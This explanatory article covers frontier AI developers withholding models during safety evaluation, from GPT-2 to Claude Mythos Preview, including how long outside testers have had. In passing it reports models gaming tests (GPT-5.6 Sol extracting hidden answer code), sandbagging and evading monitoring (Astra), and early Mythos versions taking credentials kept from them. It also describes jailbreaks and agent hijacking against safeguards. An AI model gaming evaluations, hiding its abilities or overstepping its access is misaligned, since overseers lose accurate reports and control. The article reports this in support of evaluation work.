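# Withholding frontier AI models from release while they are evaluated

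## What it means to withhold a model, and how long testing takes

AI developers sometimes finish a frontier model and then keep it from the public while they test it or build protections around it. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A hold is the period in which a developer has a usable model but keeps it from general release, which would make it available to any paying or registered user. Holds go back at least to 2019, and they drew much wider attention in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but did not make it public. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Anthropic feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

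A developer that withholds a model loses sales and part of its lead, the time by which its best model is ahead of a rival's. But it has time to learn what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold up before release. How long that takes depends on the tests. According to the published record, outside testers have usually had much less time than either of the two existing norms.

### From finished training to general release

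Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training and often keep adjusting them after the main training run ends, so there is no clear point at which a model is finished. A checkpoint may be good enough to use weeks before the version that customers receive is ready.

A developer's own staff and automated systems are the first to use a model, a stage known as internal deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's September 2026 model, has a section on this stage. For models built on Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests (checks on whether a model keeps to what its operators intend) that a model must pass before internal use. Its use is then restricted for a period before staff at large can use it as a coding agent. OpenAI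 also paused internal work that did not comply. A developer can therefore withhold a model from its own staff, but staff can usually keep using a model while it is withheld from the public.

Outside testing comes next or runs alongside. Selected organisations usually query the model on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. Some models then go through a limited preview, in which chosen outside organisations use the model for real work. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and planned a general release within weeks. General release can also happen in steps. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the European Union's code of practice for such models, gives the example of a developer that starts with registered users of its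 API (the interface through which other software calls the model) and widens access once monitoring has gone well. A few developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

A hold can block any of the outward stages. After a stage has begun, a developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls can still cut off a tester, a preview partner or the whole public within hours, but it cannot take back the answers, computer code or knowledge of software flaws that users have already obtained. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot reverse the release. People who download them can also retrain the model and remove its refusals, so the developer of an open-weight model has to find the worst that others could turn it into before releasing it.

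### Inside an evaluation period

An evaluation period is the time a developer sets aside to test a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before deciding whether to release it. The developer's safety framework, a published policy on which risks require which safeguards, mostly determines what it tests for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, compares twelve of these policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine include conditions under which the developer would halt deployment. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the point at which a model can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes a typical assessment as having two stages, assessing what the model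 can do and then whether its safeguards are sufficient for those capabilities.

Testers begin with capability tests, which are sets of tasks in areas such as biology, hacking and software engineering, and compare the scores with those of earlier models or human experts. Running the tasks is often the quick part. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, on software tasks to estimate the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts. METR considered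 none of these a robust measurement. More days of access might not have settled the question, because the problem was with the tasks and how the model approached them.

A low score also needs checking, because the model may have refused the task, the tester's prompts and tools may have been poor, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To avoid refusals, testers ask for a version without safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR one for Sol. If the tools are weak, testers build better ones or retrain the model on examples of the task, which gives a more reliable upper bound on its ability. Sandbagging is the hardest to rule out. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) recounts that an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. That method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI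 found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI deliberately pushed it to evade monitoring, though OpenAI did not report Astra doing so unprompted.

Testers then attack the safeguards. They try to get harmful help from the model with the same protections a customer would face, including its refusals and its misuse classifiers (separate systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers). Two government bodies do much of this work, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on the user's behalf. The summary also reports that CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a hijack of the agent and could impersonate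 the user about half the time.

Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI had found. AISI's findings led to several kinds of repair, including new training for the classifiers. After each fix, testers have to attack the model again to check that the old attack no longer works and to look for new ones. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) that testers had found in earlier periods, then with its newest automated attackers. The cycle of testing and repair can repeat many times and has no natural end point. A UK government summary of AISI's first two years of testing reports that safeguards are improving, but that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they examined.

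The developer therefore decides whether to release a model by judging whether attacking it is difficult enough, with outside testers informing that decision. METR worked on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of that review, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

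A late change to the model can invalidate much of this testing, because test results describe one checkpoint in one configuration. Further training changes the weights and may change the model's knowledge, its refusals and its behavior when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. A new tool or better surrounding software can make the model more capable even if the weights stay the same. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may change so much during a four-week test period that the version tested is too different from the product. Developers can give testers more time by sending an early checkpoint, but that is not the model they will release. Waiting for the final checkpoint solves this problem but leaves less time for testing. Testers received the final checkpoint of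 Sol, but METR examined an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in 2025.

Freezing the model and withholding it during testing would remove the dilemma if the tests didn't themselves give the developer reasons to change the model. How much testing must be repeated depends on what the developer changes. If it retrains only a classifier, the capability results still stand and only the attacks need repeating, but retraining the model means, in principle, repeating every test.

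### How long outside testers have had

Two documents from 2025 give the same figure for how long testing should take, at least 20 business days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July, describes this as appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. The Code is voluntary, but it helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission undertook to enforce with fines from August 2026. The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and METR (2025) notes that its own staff contributed to it. The standard says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems, though a minor update might reasonably need less. According to teiss, a 2026 US executive order invites developers to give the government nearly the same length of time, up to 30 days, with a model before partners receive it.

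Charnock and colleagues explain that testers use twenty business days, or four weeks, to design or adapt their methods, build the software that lets the model attempt a task, find bugs in that software, and run the tests repeatedly for statistical confidence. They argue that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they must rely on tests they already have.

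*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, has the fullest collection of actual testing windows. Miclchen compiled it with Claude's help and spot-checked the results. It is a secondary source, though most entries quote the developer's or tester's own report. The longest recent window was GPT-5's, at four weeks from first access to release. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR worked for about three of those four weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release day.

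The table sets the windows from GPT-5 onwards against the norm. The percentages are simple arithmetic, with a week taken as five business days.

| Model and release | Tester | Window | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work | 75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 30% (40% if these were working days) |
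| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | one week | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | three working days | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | one week | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 2 to 9 April | 30% |

All of these fall within what Charnock and colleagues treat as a short window. The rows for a single model can't be added together, because each tester has to get to know the model and debug its own tests. The clearest sign that the shortage of time matters comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It declined to give a formal assessment before the release on 5 February because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long to develop.

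The percentages give an incomplete picture of testing. They leave out the developer's own tests, which may start earlier and run longer, and they measure only time, when testers also need information about the model and access to it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that fuller information or deeper access can partly make up for a short window. METR's work on GPT-5 supports this. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

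Later in 2026, less was published about how long testing took, even as the models became more capable. METR did not say how long it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions "multiple weeks" of attacking and hardening the safeguards before the preview. At general release, OpenAI called this its most extensive evaluation period yet, but again gave no figure. A government spokesperson told ITPro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but gave no dates. The British government prefers not to disclose such details. When asked in Parliament which developers had given the institute early access, the minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that it does not give a running commentary on models under test. In one case, AISI apparently had no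 time to test a model before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched that model for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations had access. TNW had not verified the report, and Anthropic had not explained the decision.

### Pressure on a hold, and five facts about each one

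Long testing windows are rare partly because they are inconvenient. They occupy the developer's staff and can delay a launch, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Several groups have an interest in the launch date. Rivals may release an equally good model in the meantime, and customers may switch to them or may have built their own plans around the new model. Investors have paid for the training and want the revenue. Governments may want time to examine a model but may also want their own country's companies to stay ahead. Staff are divided between those who want their work in use and those who think it unsafe.

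Assessing how a particular hold fared under such pressure requires five facts: how long the developer planned to withhold the model, how long it actually did, who could end the hold, what ended it, and what reached outsiders in the meantime. The first two show whether the developer kept to its plan. The next two show whether the hold ended because the tests were done or because a competitor moved or an official gave permission. The fifth matters because partners, testers or thieves may have a model that is unavailable to the public.

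OpenAI withheld GPT-5 for about four weeks, counting from METR's first checkpoint, or less if OpenAI was still changing the model at that point. OpenAI could end the period and did so by releasing the model. In the meantime METR had access, and so did a Microsoft team that drew on more than 70 experts, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and hardly independent. The published timeline doesn't give a planned length, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it had planned on four weeks or cut a longer period short.

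## Delayed and hurried releases before 2026

In 2019, OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 because of concerns about how people might use it, and did not publish how long it planned to wait. Most of the known delayed or rushed releases from then through the end of 2025 were OpenAI's, and in all of these cases the developer alone decided when to release. The developer put more in writing in some cases than in others, which affects how well outsiders can tell whether a competitor influenced the date.

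### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue a user's text by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It built the model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights. The company announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but released only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. But by OpenAI's own account, the model took a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

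OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but that its approach would limit how many organisations did so at first and allow more time for debate about publishing such systems. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

The other three versions followed one at a time. The shares in the table are simple arithmetic. The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated text from the three larger versions out of 10. OpenAI reported the results in November. The date of the last release is from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

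| Version | Release | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 14 February 2019 | 8% | none reported |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 100% | 6.91 |

In OpenAI's own report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) call this a staged release and say OpenAI chose it in February. The February post doesn't quite support this, because it gave no schedule and didn't promise to release the larger versions. OpenAI undertook only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" appears in a May update to the post, which MIT Technology Review treated as a change of stance. In August OpenAI expected to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or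 misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. The hold lasted almost nine months, but it is not possible to say whether that was longer or shorter than OpenAI originally intended.

Some outsiders had the full model well before November. From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with selected partners, and it eventually worked with groups at Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Some partners signed an agreement that let them run the model for research, and others queried it through a secure interface. According to a summary by Solaiman and colleagues, partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to update OpenAI every four weeks, and had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on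 safety grounds.

OpenAI also monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of large-scale misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attribute their interest to the press coverage that followed the announcement, so publicity about the hold may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. They also acknowledge that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

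#### Attempts to reproduce the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two of the attempts needed few resources. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, describes his in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). He worked on the project for about 200 hours, spent €600 to €800 on cloud services, and trained the model for around a week on specialised chips that Google provided through a research programme. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He wrote in an *Addendum* that his version was imperfect but somebody could use it as a shortcut to a stronger one, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

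In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and trained their model with about $50,000 worth of computing donated by Google. It scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that a delay protects nobody if two students can copy the model, and that models like GPT-2 were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

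From then on, the public had access to the capability even though OpenAI was still withholding its own model. OpenAI nevertheless waited until November to release it. At the final release, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had published larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

#### Why OpenAI released it, and what it learned

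OpenAI's tests had not clearly shown that the model was safe to release. In August the company had estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The detector it published in November was right about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. The Middlebury researchers had found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a small set of examples) to produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

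OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 because the last step up in size seemed to add little. The credibility score rose by only 0.19, compared with 0.65 for the previous step, and OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse of the versions already public. That finding gives only limited support to staged release, because it would be expected both if the delay gave people time to prepare and if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

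The likelihood that others would replicate and publish such models was one factor in OpenAI's decision to release the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, according to its May update. But there is no sign that a rival's product determined the November release date, and OpenAI had little money at stake because it was not yet selling access to its models.

Solaiman and colleagues found it hard to weigh benefits against harms before publication and called for better methods. Negotiating access with each partner took a long time, and no single agreement suited everyone, so they suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. They warned that every additional partner makes a leak or hack more likely. They also wanted developers to talk to each other more. Before the announcement, OpenAI had not known whether other laboratories were close to a similar system, and afterwards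 it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. Gokaslan and colleagues, in turn, tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers about technical details and failed.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later paper on ways of releasing AI systems, reports that staged release remained controversial and still had no standard time frame. It estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

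### Claude and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. The company disclosed this first hold only afterwards, in a couple of sentences of its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023).

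OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at least five months after Anthropic had trained its model, and millions of people were soon using a comparable system. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having ended the hold, but Anthropic does not name ChatGPT in the passage, so this is an inference. Anthropic does say that a rival's progress ended the hold, which makes the case unusual. The purpose of waiting was apparently to avoid advancing what the public could use. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic warns that fast progress could set off races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems, and writes that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. On that reasoning, waiting achieves nothing more once another company has released an equally capable model.

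Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had published no planned length for the hold, and nobody else could have ended it. The software companies Notion and Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo had used Claude in a closed trial for some months before Anthropic opened it to more businesses on 14 March 2023. The general public had to wait for Claude 2 that July. The hold lasted under a year or well over one, depending on which of these counts as its end. Any policy Anthropic had of staying behind the leading public models did not last beyond March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most common benchmarks.

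OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was still testing it when it launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older, weaker model. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic widened access to Claude. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning the model, but in the accompanying system card it reported eight months of safety research, risk assessment and repeated revision. Only about seven months passed between the end of training and the release, so the two figures probably measure different things.

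OpenAI kept training and adjusting GPT-4 throughout, partly in response to what more than 50 outside experts found when they attacked it, so none of these periods measures the testing of a finished model. From 7 February, Microsoft also offered a version of GPT-4 to people on a waiting list for its new Bing search engine, though the two companies confirmed that it was GPT-4 only on the model's launch day. The hold was about five weeks shorter for those users.

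In the system card, OpenAI listed concern that racing between developers would lower safety standards among its reasons for waiting eight months before release. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the pace of the field, and they predicted that a further six-month delay would slow the race. OpenAI still released the model in March, and it does not explain in the card why it did not wait longer. The coincidence in timing with Anthropic's announcement is not evidence that either company was reacting to the other.

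### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, also known as GPT-4 Omni, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, because OpenAI's leaders had chosen a launch date in May. The Post's report, carried by the Sun Journal, was based on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The tests took just one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

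Before the testing began, OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources told the Post. According to Windows Central, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company had not cut corners.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a team can complete every test on its list and still have too little time to act on a bad result. The complaint was about the order of events, not about whether GPT-4o had turned out to be dangerous. The single week covers only the catastrophic-risk tests. OpenAI wrote in its August 2024 system card that more than 100 outside testers had worked with successive versions of the model from early March until late June, which means they started two months before the launch and continued for more than a month after it.

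The episode mattered politically because OpenAI had promised the White House in the summer of 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. Asked about the report, a White House spokeswoman said that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments. The government could not require longer testing, and the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, which quotes her, adds that it was up to the companies to ensure they met the commitments.

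The Post's sources blamed the rush on a date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI may have wanted to get in ahead of Google, which opened its annual developer conference on 14 May, the day after OpenAI's announcement, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

The Financial Times made a broader claim on 11 April 2025, that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become shorter and less thorough, with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. "It's reckless," said one person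 who was testing a model at the time and thought more capable models called for more caution. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a test of a few days could have missed them.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation explains some of the reduction, but it does less to speed up the slower work of designing new tests.

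Outside testers had only a short time with most models from late 2025 onwards, which supports the claim that testing lasted days, though GPT-5 was an exception. The comparison with GPT-4 is inexact because its six months of testing included a good deal of retraining. OpenAI also had much less experience of testing models in 2022, so it presumably spent some of that time working out what to test.

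*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* and City AM both attribute the shortened testing to competition, and City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as competitors. This explanation is plausible, and people inside the company were in a position to know, but it rests on anonymous accounts and the reporters' reading of the market. OpenAI has not published a document citing a rival's launch as a reason for shortening a test.

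### OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025

While OpenAI's staff were complaining that tests were too short, the company was preparing a release that it would postpone twice. At the end of March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. The company aimed to release it in early summer. On 10 June Altman wrote on X that the model would come later in the summer rather than in June, because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". This delay was meant to improve the product, and Altman did not mention safety.

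Altman announced the second delay on 11 July. He wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take. He explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 25 days after the announcement and about three weeks after the planned launch. It came in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

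OpenAI published the main test alongside the model. Its researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web while it learned. For hacking, they had it practise on security contests that involve breaking into a prepared system. The trained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold through its own servers and had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

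OpenAI has not given a day-by-day account of the delay, so it is unclear how much of this work it did in the extra weeks and how much before 11 July. The results do address the reason Altman gave for the delay, which an ordinary test of the version OpenAI intended to publish would not have done.

On the day of Altman's second announcement, a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of a powerful model called Kimi K2. Altman gave only safety reasons for the delay, though some observers conjectured that OpenAI wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison. There is better evidence that rivals' models influenced the decision to release. OpenAI's researchers compared their maliciously trained model with other developers' open-weight models and found that it might add slightly to their biology capabilities but did not advance the frontier much. They listed this result among the grounds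 for the release. OpenAI had made much the same argument in May 2019, when it judged that many others could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter GPT-2.

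## Claude Mythos Preview, kept to selected partners in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to around 50 organisations so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. The model was far better at breaking into software than Anthropic's earlier ones, so the company could not argue, as OpenAI had for its open-weight model, that a release would add little to what was already public. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

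### What the model could do

To break into a computer, an attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in its software, and an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's earlier models had become good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never wrote working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the new model on both. Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29.

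Anthropic also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs.

Getting these results took little skill or money. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw, and left it to work. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

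Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so rivals were likely to reach it too, even without trying. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name exploit writing as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. They were most concerned that the model could combine small footholds into a complete attack.

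Some of the model's scores overstate what it could do against a real target. Anthropic says in the system card that its Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, although the model still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed them. Outside testers found that an early version could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

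The UK's AISI reached a similar view, finding that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The danger was therefore greatest for organisations with old software and little monitoring.

### The decision and its terms

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was withholding the model largely because of its hacking skills, which are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the hold and set no test for ending it. The company judged that catastrophic risks from the model were low, and that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release.

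Anthropic ran the limited preview as a programme to repair important software, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as searching their own and open-source code for flaws or running penetration tests.

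Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Partners had more freedom in what they asked than the public would have had. Anthropic's misuse classifiers covered three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; riskier work with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and routine searches for flaws. The classifiers monitored partners' requests but did not block them, because defenders have to do many of the same things as attackers. In a public model, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most exploit development. Meanwhile, it relied on its choice of partners to prevent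 misuse.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It aimed to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. It gave no date, so there is no way to tell whether the hold ran longer or shorter than planned.

### From February to June

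Anthropic had the model for some weeks before the public heard of it. For the first time, the company kept a new model from most of its own staff during a 24-hour review, to check that it would not damage internal systems. It then gave staff access to an early version on 24 February. Some outside pilot users also had early versions. The review did not catch that early versions sometimes took reckless shortcuts in internal use, such as obtaining credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. The company admitted that it had not at first known how much risk these versions posed.

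| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes its first counts of flaws | 87 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to the programme | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 105 |

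The hold lasted 15 weeks from the start of internal use, or nine weeks from the announcement. Constantin (2026) rounds the 15 weeks up to four months in *I take responsibility*. Only Anthropic could end the hold, though it was discussing the model's capabilities with US officials. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

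On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The model came in two forms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the public form, Claude Fable 5, does not answer certain requests about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic sends to a different model, Opus 4.8. The other form, Mythos 5, has fewer safeguards. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Glasswing partners were to get it as an upgrade to the Preview.

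The public therefore got the new model's general abilities in June, but not the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to withhold its predecessor. Those skills stayed restricted, and on 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme through which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to them. The US government soon interrupted all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by ordering both suspended.

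The timing of Fable 5's release looks abrupt given what Anthropic wrote shortly before it. On 22 May the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it had not yet developed the robust safeguards needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later.

Perhaps the work was nearly finished and Anthropic was being cautious in public, or it may have settled for a less precise safeguard. On 2 June it had said the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders. Precision matters less if a blocked user still gets an answer from another model, because a mistaken block does that user less harm. In either case, Anthropic ended the hold based on its own judgement of its safeguards, and outsiders had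 no published standard to check that judgement against.

### What the hold cost Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X on 21 October 2026 that the company first had models of this class in February, did not make them generally available until June, and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (reprinted in thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He added that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's safety record. In November, Amodei wrote more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead.

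Amodei gave no figures, and he was defending his company when he wrote. His claim is still plausible, since a developer that is months ahead and withholds its best model loses some of the time when it could sell that model without an equivalent on the market. But the loss was mostly commercial, because Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work throughout the hold, and the company kept whatever help it gave to research. Anthropic also sold some access, since partners were to pay once the credits ran out. thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei listed were costly, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them.

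### What the partners found and fixed

Amodei argued that the sacrifice gave many companies time to secure their systems before models with strong hacking skills became widely available. The best evidence is in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026). By then, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

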